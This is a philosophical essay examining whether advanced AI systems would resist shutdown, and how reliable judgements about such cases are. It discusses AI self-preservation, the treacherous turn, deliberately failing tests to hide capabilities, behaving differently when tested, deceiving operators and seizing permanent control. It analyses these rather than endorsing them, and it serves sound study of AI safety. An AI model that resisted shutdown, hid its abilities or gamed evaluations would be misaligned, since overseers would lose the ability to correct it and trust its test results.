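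It is harder to decide whether the case is unusual. Machery counts a situation as unusual if people rarely encounter it in experience or in descriptions. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, but most people know many stories about machines that turn on their operators, so the case is familiar by this definition. That looks like a flaw in the definition. Novelists and screenwriters make machines rebel because it makes a good story, so people who know many of these stories have learned mainly about fiction rather than about how a superintelligence would behave.

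The philosopher Herman Cappelen, one of Machery's critics, denies that the unusualness of a case makes verdicts about it unreliable. In *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions*, he points out that there are no orange elephants, but if one is in a room and seven more walk in, everybody can say how many are there. Machery had answered an earlier version of this objection by saying that an elephant's colour isn't germane to addition. Cappelen replies that Machery never explains what "germane" means, and that colour surely is germane to a question about *orange* elephants.

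That is a fair complaint, but the elephant example suggests a workable test, which is to ask whether a judgement depends on the unfamiliar part of the case. People get the elephant question right because counting works the same way for elephants of any colour. Similarly, comparing expected utilities for the chess robot and the locked door works the same way for any agent that maximizes expected utility, however strange. But when nobody has specified the system's options and their odds, the verdict depends on the nature of minds that are unfamiliar to everyone.

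Hawke and Schoonen (2020), in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?*, suggest another way to rescue an odd case. In a Gettier case, such as the stopped clock, somebody has a reasonable belief that is true only by luck. In their main example, a man's wife hasn't come home, and a hospital tells him that it has admitted a woman of her name. He concludes that his wife is in hospital. The patient is a stranger, but his wife happens to be in a different hospital. In a study across 23 countries, 70 to 90 percent of people gave the standard verdict that he doesn't know she is in hospital.

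Hawke and Schoonen split this story into two ordinary parts. The man relied on a record that had no information about his wife, and his belief happened to be true. People can judge each part separately and then combine the judgements, without having to trust their reaction to the whole story.

Splitting up the paperclip case works less well. People can reliably judge that staying on would let the system make more paperclips, just as they can see why a shopkeeper who wants more sales keeps the shop open. But while relying on an uninformative record rules out knowledge whatever else is true, having a reason to stay on doesn't settle whether the system would try to, because a stronger reason may outweigh it. Splitting the case therefore supports goal realization, the claim that staying on would help, but not goal pursuit, the claim that the system would try to stay on.

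### Two defences of judging cases

Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that judging a case takes no special faculty of intuition. In *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice* (2025), he treats a verdict as a judgement about what would be true if the described situation came about. People make such judgements constantly. Anyone who nearly drops a bowl of soup knows that dropping it would have made a mess, because they can imagine the bowl falling and use their experience to work out what would follow.

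To show how little it matters that a case is imaginary, he sometimes opened a talk by saying that he wasn't using PowerPoint because his only PowerPoint presentation had been a disaster. Later he admitted that this was a lie and that he had never given one. His listeners had believed that he had never given a successful PowerPoint presentation. Their belief was true and they had good reason for it, but they hadn't known it, so they had been in a real Gettier case.

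If Williamson is right, a judgement about an imagined case is about as reliable as the experience people use to fill in its details. People have a lot of experience with soup but none with superintelligence. Hawke and Schoonen quote Williamson's remark that "extra caution may be called for" when scenarios are far-out. The PowerPoint story refutes the claim that *all* true, reasonable beliefs are knowledge, because one counterexample is enough. But the claim that agents with *most* goals would avoid shutdown is about a proportion, which nobody can establish from one case, however well they judge it.

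*On doing better, experimental-style*, a reply to Williamson's earlier work, argues that his defence does not answer the experimental philosophers, because they were never attacking judgement in general. This seems right, and it applies to AI too, since we can consistently trust people's judgements about everyday matters while doubting their judgements about superintelligence.

Cappelen, by contrast, denied in his 2012 book *Philosophy without Intuitions* that philosophers rely on intuitions at all. Some experimenters replied that they could drop the word and study judgements about cases. Cappelen answers them in *X-Phi without Intuitions?* by looking at how philosophers write. One of his examples is Stewart Cohen's airport case. Smith, a passenger, looks at his itinerary and says he knows that the flight stops in Chicago. Mary and John, who have an important meeting there, decide that he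 doesn't really know and go to check with the airline. Cohen considers several possible answers, gives reasons for and against them, and reaches his conclusion tentatively. He would learn very little from a poll of students' first reactions, since it wouldn't address his reasons.

Much of the literature on AI risk fits this description. Omohundro and Russell argue for their verdicts, so the right response is to check their arguments. But some of it doesn't fit, such as Arbital's 90 percent figure, which nobody can check. Even where an author gives reasons, readers may skip them and rely on the picture of the robot. Cappelen is probably right about careful authors, but that doesn't explain why their readers are convinced.

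### When expert intuition deserves trust

Research on expert intuition can help us judge whether AI experts' intuitions are better than other people's. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the failures of expert intuition, and Gary Klein its successes, but in a joint 2009 paper they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment has to be regular enough that available cues predict what will happen, and the expert has to have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those regularities. Chess masters and experienced firefighters usually meet both conditions, while stock pickers and long-range political forecasters usually don't. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the expert is right.

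Judgements about AI vary a lot by these standards:

| Judgement | Is the environment regular? | How soon does feedback come? |
|---|---|---|
| How a familiar model will handle a familiar kind of task | Mostly, until a new model replaces it | Within minutes |
| Whether a system in training will exploit a flaw in its reward | Partly, since similar flaws recur | Days or weeks, if anybody notices |
| Whether a company will keep its safeguards under commercial pressure | Weakly, since there are few companies and their incentives change | Years, and outsiders may never find out |
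| What an expected-utility maximizer with stated goals, options and odds would choose | Yes | At once, by calculation |
| Whether a superintelligence would resist shutdown | Nobody knows | None so far |

Someone who works with language models all day may well have excellent intuitions about the judgement in the top row, but they risk being just as confident about the one in the bottom row. This could happen to an optimist whose models have always been helpful, or to a pessimist who has watched dozens of systems cheat. Philosophers may be no better placed, since Machery argues that they have no special expertise in judging the situations their cases describe.

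### The warning against anthropomorphism

People usually predict one another by imagining what they would want in the other person's place. This works because human minds are alike. In 2008 Yudkowsky warned that this method would fail for AI, because the vast size of the space of possible minds "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning".

The warning applies to anyone who expects a superintelligence to be grateful to its makers, and equally to anyone who imagines being unplugged, feels dread and concludes that the chess robot would fight back. It doesn't undermine Omohundro's own argument, because that argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling anything.

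Gallow quotes Yudkowsky's warning and applies it to people who argue for convergence from the armchair. He complains, for example, that they make hidden assumptions about costs. He also objects to the common remark that a superintelligence "will be incentivised" to get resources, because it blurs the difference between goal realization and goal pursuit. He concludes that understanding the dangers of AI takes "less speculation and more careful empirical work".

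The warning is most persuasive, though, if an AI's mind is like a random draw from all possible minds. If language models instead pick up humanlike motivations from human writing, as Amodei reports, it is reasonable to test whether they behave like people. Those motivations might also be a separate reason to expect models to resist shutdown, since the people in that writing mostly don't want to die.

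### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In 2015 John Danaher, a law lecturer at Galway, compared people who fear AI with religious believers called sceptical theists. He says he wants to strengthen the arguments about AI, not ridicule the people who make them. His comparison starts from the problem of evil. Some suffering, such as that of a deer dying unseen in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose. Many atheists infer that it probably has none, and that a good and all-powerful God would not have allowed it. Sceptical theists reply that human beings understand too little about good and evil to conclude that suffering is pointless because it seems so.

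Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, finds the same reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An obvious safeguard against dangerous AI is to test a system in a closed environment and release it only after it has behaved well many times. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly system might behave well until it was too strong to stop, and only then show its real goals. He calls this the treacherous turn. The system might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it is. So, as with the deer, we can't infer how things are from how they seem.

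Critics of sceptical theism say that it proves too much, because a believer who finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding couldn't be sure that a rescue wouldn't prevent some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn has a similar problem, because a system clever enough to hide its cleverness might already exist. (His candidates in 2015 were IBM's Watson and Google's self-driving car.) He sees two ways to respond. One is to call this absurd and blame "an absurdly low modal standard", meaning that people in the debate give too much weight to things that are merely possible. The other is to take it seriously, in which case Bostrom isn't worried enough and we should shut down all AI research.

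An AI system may behave differently when it knows it is being tested, so the strength of the evidence from tests depends on how often the system recognizes them. Danaher compares the treacherous turn to David Hume's point that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but Hume's doubt applies equally to every prediction, and the sun doesn't behave differently when people are watching. Suppose that a dangerous system recognizes 80 percent of tests, behaves well in those and misbehaves in the rest. Its chance of passing ten independent tests is 0.8^10, or about 11 percent, so ten passes would be fairly good evidence that a system is safe. If it recognizes 99.9 percent of tests, it passes all ten about 99 percent of the time, and the passes are almost no evidence of safety. Researchers can try to measure how often a system recognizes a test, although a system that hides its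 abilities would make this harder.

The comparison also creates a problem for pessimists that is unrelated to testing. Danaher mentions the philosopher Lovering's argument that sceptical theism undermines every argument *for* God, because all of them assume something about what God would do. Saying that a superintelligence would be beyond our understanding undermines pessimists' arguments in a similar way. Danaher quotes the engineer Kevin Warwick asking how anyone could bargain with a machine that thinks "in dimensions you can't conceive of". Anyone who believes this should also be unsure whether the machine would resist being switched off.

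### How people respond to the arguments

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine-learning researchers, 92 of them drawn from the author lists of papers submitted to two leading conferences. They were fairly evenly split on the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous. The most common objections were that developers wouldn't give a system an objective that caused the problem, and that humans or other AI systems would be watching it. Both objections are close to LeCun's point about safeguards, and neither disputes what an agent with a badly chosen goal and no supervision would do.

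Gates's question also combined several claims. Someone who answered no might have thought that systems would have no such incentive, that they wouldn't act on it, or that it wouldn't be dangerous if they did. About half a year later, 51 percent of the participants who responded to a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. There was no comparison group, so this is weak evidence that the arguments themselves were responsible.

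Severin Field used 42 of the interviews to write statements for a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Field emailed 1,090 people and got answers from 111, about two thirds of them academics. Only 21 percent knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The abstract wrongly gives this as the share who had heard of it at all. Of all respondents, 63 percent had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, compared with 70 percent of the academics.

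Many of these experts had a view about self-preservation anyway. The averages below run from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement:

| Statement | Agree, all groups | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
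| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

The groups barely differ on whether the drives will emerge, but they differ a great deal on whether people could still turn the system off. If this is right, much of the disagreement is about what happens after a system starts to resist, which is closer to catastrophic goal pursuit than to goal pursuit. There are two reasons for caution. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only about seven answered. And "spontaneously emerge" poorly describes instrumental convergence, where a system avoids shutdown because it has worked out that shutdown would interfere with its goal.

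Machery's argument also bears on the 51 percent. As Hawke and Schoonen explain, Machery calls verdicts unreliable when irrelevant influences leave the overall responses close to chance. In one experiment 85 percent of people gave the standard verdict on the hospital story and 63 percent gave it on a stopped-clock story. The average is 74 percent, which Hawke and Schoonen regard as notable agreement. Field's experts are much closer to an even split, although some of those who didn't agree were neutral. Nobody has shown that irrelevant influences caused the split, but a randomly chosen expert's opinion does not seem to be good evidence here.

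Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research. People more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5 percent of the variation in their answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field tested the effect of reading by giving each participant one of four short texts, including a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the survey could not have detected anything but a large effect.

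The public's reactions are no easier to interpret. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a "small and scrappy" poll of Americans that went through four versions because the early results were confusing. Adding counterarguments reversed the effect. One reader of AI Impacts proposed following each counterargument with a response, to test whether people were reacting to the counterargument's content or merely to its presence.

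Longer discussion doesn't seem to settle the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people, some sceptical of AI risk and some worried about it, to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried participant's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the arguments they had heard. The participants also looked for events, mostly before 2030, that would change their minds, which was probably more useful than exchanging more thought experiments.

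### A design for testing a verdict

None of these studies shows which part of a case people are responding to, but an experiment that changed one detail at a time could. Suppose that people read about an AI system whose only goal is to produce as many paperclips as possible this year. Its operators are about to switch it off, and it can lock them out with little effort. The experiment could then ask people separately whether staying on would help the system reach its goal (goal realization), whether it would lock the operators out (goal pursuit), and whether it would go on to take permanent control away from people (catastrophic goal pursuit). Gates's question did not separate these.

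Each participant reads either this case or a version with one change. The researchers write down their predictions before collecting any answers:

| Change | Predicted effect on "Would it lock them out?" |
|---|---|
| The year is over and the system has nothing left to produce | Far fewer people say yes |
| The designers gave it a large penalty for obstructing operators | Far fewer people say yes |
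| Locking the door would use up most of the year's production | Far fewer people say yes |
| It has a human name and voice instead of a product number | No change |
| It makes drawing pins instead of paperclips | No change |
| Participants first read an unrelated story about a murder | No change |

"Far fewer" and "no change" both need numerical definitions, such as a drop of at least 20 percentage points for "far fewer". If a human name makes many more people say yes, their answers depend partly on imagining a person. If the penalty makes no difference, people aren't reasoning from the system's goals, and their judgement of the original case deserves little weight even if it is correct.

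The study should include AI safety researchers, other machine-learning researchers and members of the public in several countries. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 percent, it needs nearly 400 people for each version, so the original and six variations would take about 2,700 people in each group. That is feasible for the public but not for experts, given that Field got 111 answers from more than a thousand emails. Each expert would therefore have to judge several versions, and some would notice what changed between them.

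Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a verdict is true. Williamson points out that people rely on mental shortcuts that usually work and may be the same for everybody. When a shared shortcut fails, all the groups make the same mistake, so comparing them won't reveal it. One remedy is to include cases with a known answer, such as the chess robot with and without the penalty for obstructing its operators. Researchers could give people the odds and utilities but not the calculations, tell them that the robot maximizes expected utility, and see how often they predict its choice correctly. This would also provide some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good intuition requires. The question about permanent control has no known answer to check against, and people who judge the chess cases correctly may still be wrong about it.

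## Stating the thesis precisely enough to be tested

Even if people's judgements about shutdown turned out to be reliable, it would be unclear which claim they supported, because the usual statement of the instrumental convergence thesis contains several. Bostrom put all of these into one sentence:

1. Some means would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal.
2. This is true for a wide range of final goals.
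3. It is true in a wide range of situations.
4. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue these means.
5. The fourth claim follows from the others.

One can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. A parachute helps with nearly any goal if you have just fallen out of a plane, so it satisfies the first two claims but not the third. The fourth claim includes no number, and the phrase in Bostrom's 2014 book, "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents", is no easier to check than "many".

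Several later authors use "instrumental convergence" for a weaker claim than Bostrom did. Thorstad points out that Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo with Adam Bales, define it as a claim about what would be useful to agents and leave out what agents would do. So two people can both accept "instrumental convergence" and still disagree about whether an AI system would resist shutdown.

### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

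Gallow divides Bostrom's statement of the instrumental convergence thesis into two claims. The first is that things like power, technology and resources would probably be valuable for a superintelligence to have. The second is that it would probably be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. He thinks any argument that catastrophe is the default outcome needs the second claim, since only that claim concerns how the system would behave.

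Safety from shutdown can be valuable to the chess robot without being worth pursuing. The robot would play 500 games on average if it did nothing and 1,000 if it were certain to stay on, so safety is worth 500 games to it. But suppose the only way to get that safety is to build a backup power supply, which takes as long as playing 600 games. The robot would then play only 400 games, fewer than it would average by doing nothing.

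Even a cheap attempt can be a mistake if it might fail. Say the power supply takes only 100 games' worth of time but works half the time, and the operators always switch the robot off when it fails:

0.5 × 900 + 0.5 × 0 = 450

This is still less than 500. So unlike a claim that something is valuable to have, a claim that an agent will pursue it depends on what the agent would have to give up, the chance and consequences of failure, and the agent's other options.

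Gallow also warns that the first part can become true by definition. If "power" means being able to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, then everybody has a use for it. Everybody also has a use for free birthday candles in this sense, but nobody expects a superintelligence to hoard them. Power defined this way also depends on the agent's ends, so there is no reason to assume that humans lose whatever power a superintelligence gains.

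Others define power as having more options. This definition makes the claim informative but possibly false, because choosing among many options takes effort and having more options than your neighbours can make them resent you.

An AI system may have a good reason to take an action and still not take it, for example because it never thinks of it. Thorstad notes that many arguments assume that artificial agents optimize for goals roughly as expected-utility theory describes, and that Bales has questioned this assumption.

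### Competing goals and degree

Thorstad distinguishes goal realization, the claim that the means would help, from goal pursuit, the claim that agents would pursue them. An argument from the first to the second has to account for the drawbacks of the means, as Gallow says, and also for competing goals. Goal realization is a claim about each goal separately, but an agent usually has several and may not be willing to sacrifice the others.

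Catastrophic goal pursuit differs from ordinary goal pursuit in degree, so evidence that agents like having some money tells us little about how many would want to rule the world. Thorstad hopes to be paid every month, but he notes that hardly anyone tries to gain permanent control over humanity. Part of the reason is that they would fail, but he thinks most people also find the prospect unappealing.

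People often try to fill this gap by saying that the agents will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned, and nobody needs to fear it. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be bad enough:

- *Catastrophic underweighting*: the agent counts some kinds of human disempowerment as much less bad than it should.
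- *Rapid swamping*: the agent values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the badness of disempowering humanity.

Suppose the chess robot could play two million extra games by taking over the world. If it counts human disempowerment as no worse than losing 100 games, it gives disempowerment too little weight and takes over. If it counts disempowerment as equal to losing a million games, it still takes over, because the two million extra games are worth more to it. With that same concern for people, it would leave them alone if it valued each extra game less and less, so that no number of games was ever worth more than half a million of the early ones. Whether an agent pursues its goals catastrophically therefore depends on how its values trade off against each other, which a list of its goals doesn't reveal.

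### What it takes to promote a goal

Gallow and Thorstad mostly accept that resources would be useful and ask what follows, while Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines whether they would be useful. Most philosophers hold that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it *promotes* one of the agent's goals. For example, you have a reason to open your umbrella if you want to stay dry and the umbrella has no holes. On this view, Bostrom's argument needs the premise that acting to acquire extreme levels of physical resources promotes almost any goal.

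Sharadin points out that people who believed the conclusion might stop building such systems or start building bunkers. He doesn't think anyone should do either because of an intuitive judgement about what promotes what, even though the premise seems obvious, since spare energy can be sold and money buys nearly everything.

One family of theories says that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than some baseline. The difficulty is choosing the baseline:

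| Baseline | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| The chance if the agent does nothing | A job applicant will get the post unless he does something. Doing nothing secures him the job, but it can't beat its own baseline, so it doesn't count as promoting his goal |
| The chance if the agent doesn't do this action | Writing to the department's chair would guarantee him the job, and so would writing to the dean. If he didn't write to the chair he would write to the dean, so writing to the chair raises his chances by nothing |
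| The chance just before the agent acts | An academic who wants tenure will probably publish regularly. Publishing only now and then would lower her chances from where they stood, so it counts as working against tenure |

The last example has numbers. There is an 88 percent chance that the academic will publish regularly, which gives a 95 percent chance of tenure. There is a 10 percent chance that she will publish sporadically, which gives 75 percent, and a 2 percent chance that she will never publish, which gives 0.1 percent. Her chance of tenure before she chooses is

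0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001 ≈ 0.911

Publishing sporadically takes her from 91 percent to 75 percent, yet it is obviously a far better way to get tenure than not publishing at all.

Sharadin's solution, which he developed earlier with Dellsén, is to drop the fixed baseline and always compare two actions. Doing A *rather than B* promotes a goal if the goal is more likely to be achieved given A than given B. Publishing sporadically promotes getting tenure compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly.

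This changes what Bostrom's argument can show. Sharadin imagines a man called Brett. Cooking and eating people would promote almost any goal Brett might have better than cooking and eating poison would, but that is a reason to avoid him only if he often has to choose between the two. Similarly, acquiring extreme resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely face only those two options. It would be alarming if acquiring extreme resources also promoted almost any goal better than acquiring moderate resources, but for many goals it does not. A person with one dollar is as likely to succeed in buying a stick of gum as a person with a million, and a person who wants to be middle class has a reason to avoid the million.

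A natural objection is that Bostrom had open-ended goals in mind, such as calculating digits of pi, for which more resources always help. Sharadin answers that nobody has shown such goals to be typical, and that even for an agent with an open-ended goal, *pursuing* extreme resources may be worse than pursuing moderate ones, because it is harder and can fail more disastrously. This is Gallow's distinction again, and it seems right. The gum example is weaker, because a second dollar helps if the first one blows away, as Bostrom's agent with the 32 paperclips would notice. "Just as likely" is therefore not quite true. But the gain is tiny, and a shopper who first earns a million dollars will get the gum much later, if at all.

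Sharadin's argument is less damaging to the claim about shutdown. Agents seldom have to choose between owning everything and owning nothing, but when operators come to shut a robot down, the choice that matters is between staying on and going off. The claim still has to specify what an action is being compared with, because locking the door may promote the robot's goal compared with sitting still but not compared with asking for another hour.

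The other family of theories is based on fit. An action promotes a goal if it makes the world match the goal's content more closely, as when an agent that wants to count every grain of sand on a beach counts one more. An action can therefore promote a goal that nobody can achieve. For example, nobody can achieve the goal of achieving nothing, since that would be an achievement, but an agent can get closer to it by frustrating its other goals. On this account, neither acquiring resources nor staying switched on promotes sand-counting, because neither in itself increases the number of grains counted.

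That refutes Bostrom too easily, because the same standard implies that buying a train ticket doesn't promote visiting your mother. Sharadin acknowledges that defenders of the fit-based account usually add probability to it in some way, and once they do, a comparison is needed again. Both accounts also leave open how strong a reason is. Sharadin argues in a companion paper that any such dangerous reasons are probably very weak.

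### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the item on Bostrom's list about goal preservation, denying that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, since it is supposed to cover agents with any ends. They argue that an agent doesn't violate means-rationality by giving up a goal, because once the agent no longer has the goal, nothing requires it to take the means to it.

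Southan posted *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the forum LessWrong, and the replies there address the weak point in its argument. One critic adapts an example from the paper. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight. She knows this, doesn't press the button, and on the second day has no interest in the wall. The critic says she was irrational not to press the button, because at that point she still wanted a blue wall and her choice would prevent it.

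Southan and his co-authors anticipated this objection, which they call the delay objection. They agree that it is normally irrational to arrange things now so that you will lack the means you need later. They make an exception where the means is having the goal itself, because an agent that fails at a goal by abandoning it no longer has that goal when it fails. The critic answers that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when the failure comes.

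The critic has the better of this exchange if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. Other participants made the same point with utility functions. Write *V*₀ for the agent's present utility function, *V*ₜ for the one it will have at time *t*, and *s*ₜ for the state of the world at that time. Here are two things an agent might maximize:

- The expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all times. This agent judges the whole future by its present goal.
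- The expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ). This agent judges each moment by whatever goal it will have then.

Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day for 100 days, but could switch after the first day to caring only about cakes. If it judges the switch by its current goal, it expects 1,000 paperclips if it keeps that goal and 10 if it switches, so it keeps the goal. An agent that wants to satisfy whatever goal it ends up with would like to switch to something very easy to satisfy. An agent that looks only one day ahead has no preference, because it makes ten paperclips today in both cases.

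Southan replied that the argument isn't about particular utility functions and doesn't predict what an agent will do. He accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and that an AI system might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. This makes the conclusion much less reassuring than it sounds. Perhaps no rule of rationality forbids an agent to drop its goals, but if developers build agents of the first kind, those agents will still protect their goals. The paper does establish that the claim "rational agents preserve their goals" needs an extra premise about how the agents value futures in which they want something else.

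Hardly anyone would deny that the chess robot has a reason to lock the door, since its utility function counts tomorrow's games and shutdown would prevent them. Yet the reasoning about Marian would imply that it has none. A robot that is off has no goals, so letting the operators switch it off never leaves it failing at a goal it has. Anyone who accepts the argument about Marian would have to explain why the robot is different.

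### Two senses of "intelligence"

The thesis also has to specify what the agents are like. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the argument for risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means more of the general ability that humans have in the first premise and skill at finding ways to reach a given goal in the second. With that change in meaning, the conclusion doesn't follow.

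They then try using one meaning of "intelligence" in both premises. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, so a superintelligence should be able to as well. If both are about means-ends skill, the first looks doubtful, because programs that play Go better than any human already have that skill, and they are harmless because they have no information about anything beyond the board.

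To become dangerous, a Go-playing program would have to think about things outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also question its goal. They imagine a hugely improved program, AlphaGo+++, and list thoughts that the argument requires it to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and thoughts that it apparently must never have, such as that some things are more important than winning at Go. They consider the line between the two lists arbitrary.

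Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, answered them the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that means-ends skill is enough for both premises. A superintelligence could *consider* any thought that a human can, but it wouldn't have to *accept* it. For example, greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese. The thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is false if "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go. If it means more suffering, the program can accept the thought and not care.

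Häggström also describes how an AI might reflect on its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers switching to preserving ecosystems. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is which would lead to more paperclips. By that standard it should usually keep its current goal, but there are exceptions. If a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the maximizer switched, and offered 10^17 paperclips for switching, the maximizer would rewrite its own goal.

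He concedes one gap in his reply. There might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and feel compelled to act on. He doubts this combination, which he calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", but if it is true, most of his reply fails. He admits that the reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal. It also assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by its current goal, the assumption that separates the two kinds of agent in the debate about Marian.

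Häggström is right that being able to think about ethics is different from being motivated by it. Müller and Cannon's example of a Go program is still useful, because it shows that a system can be very good at a task without representing the possibility of being turned off. A claim about shutdown should therefore cover only agents that represent themselves, their operators and the off switch, and can make plans involving all three. Language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about people switching computers off, come much closer to meeting these conditions than AlphaGo did.

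### How bad, and how likely

"Disempowerment" is also ambiguous. Thorstad mentions work by Bales on the different notions it covers, and says one might doubt whether the most troubling of them will come about. These notions can differ widely. In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne distinguish extinction, near-extinction, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI systems rule politically but may leave people a good deal of personal freedom. They count all but the last as existential risks.

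If disempowerment includes loss of control, Carlsmith's fifth premise becomes easier to satisfy. But his sixth, that disempowerment would drastically reduce the value of the future, becomes much less certain than his 95 percent estimate implies, since people might live well under such a government. A reader who uses the mild sense for the fifth premise and the severe sense for the sixth will overestimate the overall probability.

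Cappelen and his co-authors used instrumental convergence as one of several reasons to doubt that powerful AI systems will have goals that keep humanity safe. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, objects that the thesis is too weak to support this doubt. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always want more. Svarc argues that showing a threat to humanity requires a much stronger claim, which he calls Instrumental Power Risk. This is the claim that, for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI system's best chance of getting what it wants, all things considered, is to pursue power even if that destroys humanity. It is close to Thorstad's catastrophic goal pursuit.

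In their responses to critics (2025), Cappelen and colleagues accept the point about degree but deny that they need so strong a claim, since they did not set out to prove that alignment will fail. Their argument needs convergence to take only "a few percentage points" off the probability that alignment succeeds. They divide the estimate into three questions: how likely an AI system is to seek power and self-preservation at some point over the next few thousand years, how likely people are to treat it very badly, and how likely a catastrophe is if both happen. They suggest that AI systems may live in hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals.

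They don't need large numbers. If the answers were 70, 30 and 20 percent, the result would be

0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042

or about four percentage points, less any overlap with catastrophes that would have happened for other reasons.

This is a good reply to Svarc. Inconclusive evidence can still be worth having, and four percentage points is a lot when the outcome is the destruction of humanity. It answers Thorstad and Gallow less well, because they attack the view that convergence makes catastrophe the default. It also relies on a narrower claim than Bostrom's, since the second question is about how people will behave and the third is about agents that people have mistreated. All three probabilities are currently guesses. A modest conclusion requires weaker evidence, but someone still has to specify which agents and situations the 70 percent applies to.

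### A form for stating the claim

Some work on shutdown already specifies its conditions. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks how to design agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent that tricks its operators into pressing the button is also out of their control, but a thesis that mentions only avoiding shutdown doesn't cover it.

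The disagreements above come down to six questions that a claim about convergence should answer. Here they are for two versions of the claim that agents with most goals would avoid shutdown:

| Question | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Which agents? | Expected-utility maximizers that judge the future by their present goals and know about the button | AI systems that companies deploy, that can plan better than people and that understand their own situation |
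| Which goals, and how weighted? | All utility functions over a stated list of outcomes, with no outcome favoured in advance | The goals that training actually produces, weighted by how often it produces them |
| Which situations? | One choice, in which staying on leaves more outcomes within reach than shutdown does, and resisting has no cost or risk | The situations these systems will meet, including ones where resistance is costly or likely to fail |
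| Which means? | Pressing a button that cancels the shutdown | Anything that stops people from shutting the system down, including deceiving them and disabling their equipment |
| Compared with what? | Letting the shutdown happen | Every other available option, including asking for more time, finishing early and leaving the work to a successor |
| To what degree? | Resisting is the better option under more than half of the weighted goals, and nothing follows about further power | More than half of such systems would go far enough that, if they succeeded, people would permanently lose control of them and of their own future |

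The threshold of "more than half" is a choice, and someone could reasonably pick a lower or higher one. Christian Tarsney, for instance, distinguishes three strengths of convergence. It is important to choose the threshold before looking at the results.

The weak version is a mathematical claim, so a proof or a counterexample can settle it. It could be true even if no company ever builds a system that resists shutdown. The strong version is a prediction. Evidence against it would include capable systems that regularly let people switch them off when they had unfinished work, knew how to resist and had good reason to think resistance would succeed. A system that complies because it cannot resist is no evidence either way.

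Most of the interesting claims lie in between, and changing one answer at a time leads to them. For example, suppose everything in the weak version stays the same, except that pressing the button loses the agent, say, a tenth of what it could otherwise achieve. Some of the goals that were better served by pressing the button will now be better served by leaving it alone, and how many depends on how the goals are weighted.

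## Proving that most reward functions favour keeping options open

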